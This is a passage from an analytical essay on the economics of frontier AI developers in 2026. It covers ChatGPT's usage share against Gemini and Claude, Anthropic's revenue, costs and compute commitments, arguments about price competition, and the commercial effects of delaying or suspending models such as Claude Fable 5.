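| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | not counted |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

News stories about ChatGPT's decline usually rely on browser visits, which miss roughly nine-tenths of its use. ChatGPT had about 5.9 billion browser visits in September 2026, compared with 61 billion sessions across browsers and apps. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* reports that ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell from 86 percent in January 2025 to 64 percent a year later.

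ChatGPT has also lost share on the broader measure, though much more slowly. Its sessions grew by 24 percent in the year to September 2026, while sessions with all six assistants grew by 37 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026). These growth rates imply that ChatGPT's share fell from about 89 percent to 81 percent. Claude's sessions grew twentyfold, accounting for 26 percent of the total increase.

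ChatGPT's browser visits rose by a tenth between February and September 2026, even as its share fell by five points. It had 5.35 billion visits in February, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026). The fall in share may also have stopped. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT at roughly 53 percent of browser visits in May and Gemini at 27 to 28 percent, so ChatGPT had regained a little ground by September.

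Sessions are also a better guide to time spent than user counts, although one session may be a single question and another an afternoon's work. ChatGPT's 61 billion monthly sessions come to about 50 for each weekly user, while Gemini's 5 percent of the 76 billion total comes to about four for each monthly user. This comparison overstates ChatGPT's lead, because a monthly count includes more occasional users and Graphite's data may miss people who use Gemini through other Google products. But these problems probably don't explain a twelvefold difference, and Gemini's many users don't seem to open it very often. In the United States, the two apps are closer in number of users, with about 50 million for ChatGPT and 29.5 million for Gemini, according to Salience's *Similarweb 2026 Generative AI Landscape* (2026).

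### When another company had the best model

OpenAI has usually had the top-scoring model, so ChatGPT has rarely had to compete without it. One exception was the summer of 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead for 84 days. ChatGPT reached 200 million weekly users that August and 250 million in October. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead for 23 days in late 2025, and ChatGPT still gained 100 million weekly users between October and February. *OpenAI's ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly users, 1 billion milestone is near* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected January and February to be its best months ever for new subscribers. These short periods behind did ChatGPT no visible harm, but they don't show what would happen if it fell behind for a year.

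ChatGPT's growth slowed while it had the best model. GPT-5 took first place in August 2025, and no rival passed it for 103 days. ChatGPT accounted for most of the worldwide sessions with the six assistants, and total sessions grew by only 2.3 percent between July and December. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. PYMNTS, citing The Information, attributes the slowdown to competition and a backlash against GPT-5.

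ChatGPT's growth returned in 2026, perhaps more because of what OpenAI gave away than because of its best model. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and lifted their limits on text chats, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Subscribers had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By early November, ChatGPT had added about 200 million weekly users in two months, according to an interview with Adam Fry, the head of OpenAI's consumer business, reported in Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Other things changed in those months too, so the free offer may not be the cause.

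Most consumers never use a frontier model, and sometimes developers don't give them access to one. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). Google gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. A developer can withhold its best model and lose few ordinary users, as long as the model it offers them is good enough for recipes, homework and emails.

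### How Google recovered

Google gained users by giving its assistant away and putting it in products people already used. Android Central's *Battle of Gen AI* (2026) reports that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free in March 2025, four days after the model's debut. Later that year Google's image tool, Nano Banana, went viral, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, partly credited the tool for Gemini's rise to 650 million users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* also points to Google's promotion of Gemini on Android phones, including notifications that steered people's searches to it.

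Most ChatGPT users never left Google, so Google didn't need to win them back. According to Similarweb, more than 90 percent of people who used ChatGPT in spring 2026 also used Google. In October Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that he credited AI features. Google is merging ordinary search with AI Overviews (written answers above the results) and AI Mode (a conversational version of search). Search revenue for the third quarter rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion.

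Nobody knows how much of this activity competes with ChatGPT. Graphite estimates that Google's Android app has 11.8 billion sessions a month in the United States, compared with about 6.7 billion for the six assistants together, but it can't tell how many of the Android sessions are searches, as opposed to translation, image recognition or reading the news. If even a quarter of them involved questions people might otherwise have asked ChatGPT, Google would be a much stronger competitor than its 5 percent share suggests.

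Google's late start therefore seems to have left people mostly in the habit of opening ChatGPT when they want an assistant, but Google seems to have kept the search business that ChatGPT threatened. Few other companies could start late and be protected in the same way. A startup that arrived in March 2023 had no billion-user products to put its assistant in.

### A survey of enthusiasts

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of which assistants people used and why. Most of its results come from 237 respondents. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82 percent had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 53 percent at least three.

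Most people who had changed their main assistant had left ChatGPT. It was the previous choice of 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude and 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. Only 12 of ChatGPT's 139 users had come to it from another main assistant. Most people began with ChatGPT, which could explain this pattern. If 80 percent of people start with ChatGPT and everyone is equally likely to switch, 80 percent of switchers will come from ChatGPT. To measure loyalty, a survey would have to follow each assistant's users and count how many left.

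ChatGPT users in the survey who had started with it also gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 from those who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first assistant sets the standard for later ones, which would be an advantage of going first. However, the survey collected ratings only from recent users, so it may have missed people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and stopped using it. The group that started with another assistant also contained just 39 people, many of whom may have chosen that assistant because it suited them better.

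Awan and colleagues conclude that assistants are interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that people choose ChatGPT mainly for its interface and Claude for its answers and its fit with their work. People who have used several assistants also don't necessarily divide their work equally among them, and most firms on Azure didn't divide theirs equally among models.

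The survey's biggest problem is its sample, which was recruited mainly through professional networks and Reddit groups about AI. Four-fifths of the respondents used an assistant daily, and 28 percent were software developers. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that casual users are underrepresented, and these users are the most likely to stay with a famous name. The survey is decent evidence that enthusiasts can switch easily, but it provides little evidence about the other billion users.

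### Brand and habit

Brand and habit are the ties to users that come most directly from going first. In the survey, 72 percent of ChatGPT's users had never used an assistant before it. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which uses OpenAI's own data, shows that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. Stronger habits could explain this, but so could better models. A competitor can't easily use advertising to become the product people think of when they think of AI.

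News can still lead people to change which chatbot they use. In early 2026 OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and some users responded with a boycott called "QuitGPT". The analytics firm Statcounter counts how often people click from a chatbot to another website. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reports that Claude's share of these clicks rose from 0.92 percent in January to 2.91 percent in March, then slipped to 2.66 percent in April, so most of the gain outlasted the news. Claude had no head start and was not preinstalled on phones, so its growth since then is the best evidence that consumers can be persuaded to try something else. Even so, ChatGPT had more users at the end of the year than before the boycott.

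### Saved memory

Saved memory could tie consumers to an assistant much as stored context could tie businesses to a supplier. OpenAI is building on this with Dots, personal agents it launched in September 2026. A dot works on its own virtual computer, draws on the user's earlier conversations, and can connect to more than 10,000 services, including Gmail and Instacart, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill or watching for apartments within the user's budget. Someone who switched after a dot had handled the household's bills and appointments for a year would have to teach the new agent a lot.

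There is little sign that memory was keeping people with ChatGPT before Dots. When Awan and colleagues asked users what they most wanted from their assistants, better long-term memory was the second most common request. Users can also download their ChatGPT conversations and give them to another assistant. And Google can learn about customers from the email, calendars and search histories it already stores for a huge number of people. The advantage from memory therefore goes to whichever company a person has trusted with the most information, which may not be the one that launched its assistant first.

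### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some users are loyal to a particular model rather than to the company. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested that the new model was colder, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was under a million people, although the share among subscribers must have been higher because free users couldn't choose it. ChatGPT kept growing afterwards. The episode suggests that a small number of users are strongly attached to a particular model, and that their attachment can hurt the company as well as help it, because any upgrade may remove the model they came for and give them less reason to stay.

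### Places that companies can buy

Default placement depends least on being first. Google can put Gemini on Android phones and in Chrome because it controls both, and it has long paid for placement on devices it doesn't control. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case over search showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app, but let it keep paying for placement.

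Default placement can also shift from one company to another. Apple let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT from December 2024, then in January 2026 chose Google's models as the basis for a new Siri. Meta AI's 1.2 billion monthly users show how many people a default can reach, but Gemini has few sessions per user, which is a reason to doubt that reach alone creates a habit.

### What free users are worth

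More than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. By December it had more than 100 million paying users in total, according to ITHome. The paying share of weekly users rose from about 7 percent to about 8 percent, while the number of weekly users grew by a third. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had a significant lead over its rivals in paying consumers. If 50 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus, they would bring in $12 billion a year, but the real figure is lower because some have the cheaper Go plan.

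Advertising could make ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users valuable. Similarweb found ads in 14 percent of US desktop chats with ChatGPT in May 2026 and in 26 percent a month later. As a rough comparison, Google's search business has revenue of $63.35 billion a quarter, or about $6.40 a month for each of the 3.3 billion people who visit search engines. At that rate, ChatGPT's free users would bring in about $84 billion a year. At a tenth of it, they would bring in about $8 billion.

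The lower figure seems more realistic for now. People often search when they are about to buy something, and Google has spent more than two decades signing up advertisers. Over 90 percent of AI assistant sessions take place outside the United States, mostly in countries where ads sell for less.

Free users also cost money to serve. At 50 sessions a month, even one cent per session would come to 50 cents per user, most of the 64 cents that a tenth of Google's rate would bring in. Cheaper models help. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. But Dots still need a lot of computing, and OpenAI offers them only on Plus and more expensive plans. Memory could therefore tie customers who already pay most tightly to ChatGPT, while free users can move to Gemini and lose little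 except their old chats.

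## Does a lead earn enough before it is matched?

A developer with the best model can charge a premium for it, but rivals usually catch up within a few months. After that, the price of the same ability falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that stopped improving its model would soon earn very little from it.

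The newest models get cheaper much more slowly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens in early 2025. Its successor Sonnet 5.5 costs $2, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The price fell by a third in about a year and a half, while the model improved greatly. Anthropic's customers have received most of the progress as better models rather than lower prices.

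### Tokens and finished jobs

The price of an answer can rise even when the price per token falls. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, which comes to 2 cents. A newer one costs $2 per million but reasons for 50,000 tokens first, which comes to 10 cents. The price per token has dropped by 80 percent, but the answer costs five times as much. Agents add to this effect because they call the model many times while they read files, run tests and correct mistakes. Estimates based on token prices therefore tend to show faster declines than estimates based on finished jobs.

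Long reasoning also uses output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens. PitchBook (2026) explains that a model reads a whole prompt in one pass but goes through all its parameters again for each token it writes. Anthropic charges five times as much for output from its Opus models as for input.

A buyer who has to check the work will care most about how often the model succeeds. If failed attempts have to be repeated,

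cost per finished job = (cost of tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

The next table combines Anthropic's list prices for output tokens with invented success rates for a job that takes 100,000 output tokens. The last column includes $20 worth of an engineer's time to check each attempt.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per finished job, no checking | Cost per finished job, with checking |
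|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $1 | 60% | $1.67 | $35.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | $2 | 80% | $2.50 | $27.50 |
| Fable 5.1 | $5 | 90% | $5.56 | $27.78 |

If checking is free, the buyer should choose Sonnet. If checking costs $20, Opus is the cheapest overall, even though its tokens cost twice as much as Sonnet's, and Fable is almost as cheap despite costing five times as much as Sonnet per token. So a company may pay a lot more for the newest model even when an older one is nearly free, but only until a rival sells the same success rate for less.

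Price cuts have cost Anthropic fairly little so far. Sacra estimates that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, less than 4 percent of third-quarter revenue. Growth in usage more than made up for the loss.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November. The table draws on Sacra's profile and Financial Express, both of which report on the amended filing. The first-quarter operating result and the split of compute spending between the first two quarters are calculated from the published totals.

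| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | –$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | –$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's finances are much better than in earlier years. It had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that compute costs fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of that year to 55 percent in the first half of 2026.

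Headlines reported a much larger loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, so the value of what it owed noteholders rose as its shares became more valuable. The charge involved no cash payment, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the same period.

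A temporary discount may account for much of Anthropic's second-quarter profit. Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* cites a filing by SpaceX, which rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month but charged less in May and June. If the discount averaged more than 39 percent over those two months, it was worth more than the whole profit. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* says the end of the discount may have helped push Anthropic back into a loss.

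The third quarter also had unusual costs. Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, and recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic therefore roughly breaks even while it grows, which is better than most critics expected but far from proof that a lead is profitable.

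### Do customers have to be won again?

Model versions less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to a disclosure that the finance newsletter OnlyCFO quotes. This could mean that Anthropic has to win its customers again with every model, or that existing customers upgrade.

The disclosure can't settle this because it counts models, not customers. The figure would be 100 percent even if every customer moved to the latest Claude on its release day and never considered leaving Anthropic. Minor updates count too, and Anthropic released four versions of Opus alone between April and September.

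Growth is the main reason that newer models brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. All of the $4.73 billion that Anthropic earned in the first quarter came from models that were more than six months old by the end of September. If customers had kept spending exactly that much on those older models, newer ones would still have brought in the other $12.2 billion of third-quarter revenue, or 72 percent. Because the actual share was over 80 percent, revenue from the older models must have fallen by at least 28 percent in half a year. That is a fast decline for a software product, but most of the spending on new models was money that customers hadn't been spending on Claude in the winter.

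A better test is what happened when Anthropic's models were less popular. thezvi thinks the company struggled in the third quarter because people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic had to win its customers again with each new model, its revenue should have fallen, but it rose by 47 percent. That was down from 144 percent growth the quarter before, and price cuts account for only about five points of the difference. Weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without losing it existing business. Ramp's data fit this account, since few businesses cancel and many pay both companies.

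So existing customers mostly upgrade, while new work goes to whichever developer is ahead. Sacra similarly describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move tasks between them after new releases. If this is right, Anthropic's growth should have picked up after it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose 23 percent in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That shows no sign of a pickup by then, but large customers may need more than five weeks to move their work.

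If Anthropic had released nothing new and its revenue had stayed at the second-quarter level, it would have earned $5.4 billion less in the third quarter, or about a third of its revenue. A pause would not have cut revenue by 80 percent, because customers would have kept using the previous models.

### Is a new model an investment or a running cost?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Anthropic counts the cost of developing models as research and development, which gross margin leaves out. Ordinary software companies do the same, but they can sell each product for years. OnlyCFO argues that Anthropic's gross margin isn't really comparable with theirs because its models have such a short life.

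As an illustration, OnlyCFO moved half of Anthropic's R&D into the cost of sales, which would make the gross margin for the first half of 2026 about 55.5 percent. The choice of half was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If R&D were 50 percent of revenue, for example, the margin would be 80.5 percent with none of it included and 30.5 percent with all of it. Anthropic had an operating loss of about 4 percent of revenue in that half-year, so any margin left after all R&D was too small to cover sales, marketing and administration.

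Some selling costs also rise with every sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle almost half of Anthropic's revenue through their cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from the German site Aktiencheck. A reader commenting on OnlyCFO's article noted that Anthropic's sales and marketing costs rose by $2.6 billion in the first half of the year, apparently because of fees to such partners. Gross margin also excludes these fees, so it overstates the profit on an extra customer.

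Whether model development belongs in the cost of sales depends on what the spending achieves. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on a model that earns $6 billion above its serving costs during six months on sale. That model has made $2 billion. But if the developer spends $7 billion on a successor in the same six months, it reports a loss of $1 billion. The $7 billion is a good investment if the successor earns $10 billion above its serving costs. If the successor only keeps customers from leaving and earns another $6 billion, the spending is a running cost, and the developer loses money for as long as it keeps competing.

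Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so its spending on models has bought a lot of growth. That spending would look more like a running cost if it kept growing after revenue flattened. Anthropic also warns investors that a training run can fail after weeks or months, in which case the developer has paid for a model it can't sell.

### Bills for the next twenty years

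Anthropic has to pay for computers long before it knows how many customers it will have. The amended prospectus lists total commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Most of the rest runs to 2045.

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion over those 12 months, slightly less than the payments due. After that, the payments would average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing just to pay for the computers it has already ordered.

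Customers have promised far less in return. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, less than it earned in the third quarter. If customers leave for a better model, Anthropic still has to pay for most of the computers that would have served them.

Some contracts bind Anthropic more than others. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic can leave its SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice what it needed to pay the next year's commitments. It could survive a few months of poor sales, but permanently slower sales would be much harder to afford.

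### Will prices fall to the cost of serving?

Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using an AI model towards the cost of producing each token, as in Bertrand's theory of price competition. They think the market for access to models meets that theory's conditions unusually well. At least three companies make similar frontier models, and buyers can see the similarity in public benchmarks. The companies have similar costs, can change prices freely and can serve customers anywhere, and buyers can easily switch between them.

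They support the theory with the history of six industries that needed enormous investment.

| Industry | What happened to the companies that built it |
|---|---|
| Railroads | American lines returned an estimated 15 percent a year until 1860, then many went bankrupt as capacity caught up with demand |
| Electricity | Margins became thin |
| Telecoms and fiber | Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion |
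| Airlines | Net margins are typically 2 to 4 percent, often less than the cost of capital |
| Cloud computing | Providers kept good margins with special services, fees for moving data out and spending commitments |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC kept good margins through a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips |

The railroads are the most useful comparison for interpreting Anthropic's accounts. High returns during a shortage were a very poor guide to what investors would earn once everyone had finished building. Narayanan and Kapur make the same point about AI developers, whose losses and profits both come from a transitional period. They expect developers to be caught in the commodity trap when expensive training stops producing much better models and they can no longer escape a price war by releasing something new.

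This makes the argument hard to test in 2026. Healthy margins today don't refute it, because it concerns a later period. The histories also may not apply to AI. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, not the economics of infrastructure, kept railroad, electricity and telecom companies from earning more. If he's right, lightly regulated AI developers might do better.

Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that high volume can't make up for the industry's low margins. By their estimate, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years at a net margin of 5 percent would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. Their calculation seems to count the investment twice, because net margin is what remains after a company has paid for its data centers, either through rent or by writing off their cost over several years. If half of revenue went to data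 centers, the industry would need $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, which is still a vast sum but a tenth of their estimate.

Their argument about price competition doesn't depend on this calculation. Three replies to it deserve more attention.

### Scarce computers

Developers can fight a price war only if they have enough spare computers to serve each other's customers. SemiAnalysis argues that they don't, and that the shortage will keep margins high. It estimates that Anthropic's margin on serving its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent while its revenue run rate grew from $9 billion to $44 billion (cited in Galileo Research, 2026). Evans (2026), who considered capital the only barrier to entry, also thinks that serving models clearly earns more than it costs, although he considers prices and margins far from settled.

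But scarcity raises a developer's costs as well as its prices. Anthropic paid the owners of computers $5 billion for expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, and its margin fell. The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo therefore expect hardware companies and firms that put AI to use in businesses to capture most of the value.

A shortage also encourages everyone to build. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments will add supply that helps end the shortage, and its rivals are ordering too. Narayanan and Kapur consider the shortage temporary, and the fiber boom is a good reason to agree. Even if they are right, the shortage could last for several model generations, long enough for a lead to earn a great deal.

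### Better models

PitchBook argues that Anthropic is winning on value, not price, which fits with customers' reluctance to switch to much cheaper open-weight models. Their reluctance can be sensible because a small difference in success rates is worth a lot when mistakes are expensive, as in the earlier calculation of the cost of a finished job.

This kind of differentiation protects a developer only while its model is better, and it seems to be weakening for ordinary work. Ramp's customers have given a smaller share of their work to the most advanced models since August 2026. In one week of August, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra, although a ranking by spending would look quite different.

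Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who may be using Claude to catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. OnlyCFO thinks most of this came from rivals distilling Claude. If so, Anthropic must either give up these sales or help competitors match its models sooner.

### Selling more than a model

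Narayanan and Kapur think developers can escape the price war by selling finished products and services instead of bare access to a model. IBM did something similar when computers became a commodity, and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telecom companies tried this too but failed, and other companies made the money from services that ran on their networks.

Anthropic's customers already buy more than model access. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that over half of those worth at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that the investment bank Baird calculates that business users of Claude who adopt Claude Code spend about 20 times as much. Heavy users are the most likely to adopt a coding tool, though, so the tool may explain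 only part of that difference.

Most revenue still comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to run a customer's agent on its own systems, so an agent that runs continuously brings in about $58 a month before token fees. That is hardly enough to make up for the revenue lost in a token price war. Narayanan and Kapur would reply that applications can also earn money from token fees, because customers can't replace a finished product as easily as a model.

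When an AI developer moves into applications, it also starts competing with its own customers. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to Sacra. Cursor built its own coding model on one of Moonshot's open-weight models, which lets it keep its users while buying less from Anthropic. A developer gains from this strategy if its applications earn more than it loses in sales to the companies those applications compete with.

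### OpenAI's unaudited figures

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has usually had the top-scoring model. It filed for an IPO on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to another PitchBook report (2026), but the filing is confidential, so its accounts aren't public. Every figure in the table below is unaudited, and several are forecasts. They come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025), DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, TensorFeed and Galileo Research.

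| OpenAI | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue, end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | Press report | Weber and Renbarger |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13 billion | Forecast from late 2025 | DonanımHaber |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | Unaudited report | TensorFeed |
| Loss per dollar of revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $1.22 | Unaudited report | TensorFeed |
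| Cash used, 2026 | $14 billion | Forecast from late 2025 | DonanımHaber |
| Cash used in total, to 2029 | $115 billion | Forecast from late 2025 | DonanımHaber |
| First positive free cash flow | After 2030 | Leaked forecast | Galileo Research |

If TensorFeed's figures are right, OpenAI lost about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost 35 cents per dollar of revenue in the same quarter. OpenAI had the best model throughout that quarter in Epoch AI's September scores, so first place on a general index doesn't guarantee profits. ChatGPT's free users probably explain part of the difference, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

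The leaked forecasts also cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapur's assumption that developers have similar costs. Galileo Research reports that Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion a year, while OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion in 2028. A company that can stay at the frontier on a quarter of its rival's spending needs much less revenue from each lead. But these forecasts go out of date quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic was aiming for $70 billion of revenue in 2028, and its run rate passed that level within a year.

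### What shareholders are paying for

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The company settled on $83 the next day. The shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie vor dem Debüthoch* (2026) reports that they fell to $81.91 on 24 November and recovered to $110.76 on 1 December. Anthropic has published no results since those of 2 November, so these swings don't reflect new accounts.

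The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. At a share price of $110.76, the valuation is about $2 trillion. A 5 percent return on that would require an annual profit of $100 billion, which is more than Anthropic's entire run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October. Investors at that price are therefore paying mainly for profits from models that don't exist yet. Analysts disagree widely about those profits, with price targets from $90 at HSBC to $300 at Arete Research.

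## What happened to developers that delayed or withheld models?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model or stopped training one, which provides some direct evidence of how restraint affects a developer's business. The best evidence would come from a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to a company's sales forces it to change course, so that researchers can attribute what follows to the change. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes closest, because the government ordered it. In the other cases the companies chose when to hold back, and all of them did so during a boom.

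| Episode | Who decided | What stopped | For how long | Did training continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | General release | About two months, until a version with safeguards came out | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, from 12 June | US government | All access | Less than 12 weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | OpenAI | Some training of its most capable models | Two weeks, then about eight weeks at most | No |
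| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | Release | For good, with GPT-6.2 following on 17 November | Only part of the time |
| A Muse model, September | Meta | Release | Probably several weeks | – |

### Two months without Mythos

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations, and everyone else had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos Preview but has safeguards that restrict some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic also sells a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, called Mythos 5, and still limits who can use it.

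Anthropic therefore delayed a release without slowing its research. It could also sell Opus 4.7, which came out in April. The danger was that OpenAI would use the two months to win customers with GPT-5.5, which was generally available and nearly as good at coding.

Anthropic did very well despite withholding a model. Its run rate rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by late May, according to Particle News, and it overtook OpenAI in the number of US businesses paying for its products. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that it then raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which was higher than OpenAI's. Investors evidently didn't see the withheld model as a sign of weakness. They may even have liked the decision, because saying that a model is too dangerous for general release also suggests that it is very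 capable.

### A model that vanished overnight

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to the statement in Davison's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem Anthropic called narrow. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Fable was back by 1 September, when Anthropic launched version 5.1.

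Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few customers can have relied on it heavily, but its sudden loss still caused trouble. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens of the software firm Avantra recalls that teams which had planned for any model to disappear "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble". The article also cites a survey of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Losing one model is a much smaller shock than losing a supplier, and most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without leaving Anthropic.

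Withdrawing a model breaks software that customers have already built on it, while a late release doesn't, so in this respect the suspension probably did more commercial harm than a voluntary delay would. But the government ordered the suspension, so customers had no reason to blame Anthropic's caution. They might be less forgiving of a company that repeatedly chose to switch off its own models.

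Whether the suspension slowed Anthropic's growth depends on how we measure growth. The next table combines the run rates from Particle News with Sacra's estimates for July and October. The monthly figures are approximate.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Added per month | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to late May | $14 billion to $47 billion | $9 billion | 40% |
| Late May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | $9 billion | 18% |
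| July to October | $65 billion to $80 billion | $5 billion | 7% |

Anthropic's percentage growth rate more than halved around the time the suspension began, but its growth in dollars held steady until August. The suspension looks terribly damaging if revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 40 percent a month, though at that rate it would have multiplied 57-fold in a year. If Anthropic would instead have kept adding $9 billion a month, the damage appears to have come later, from something else.

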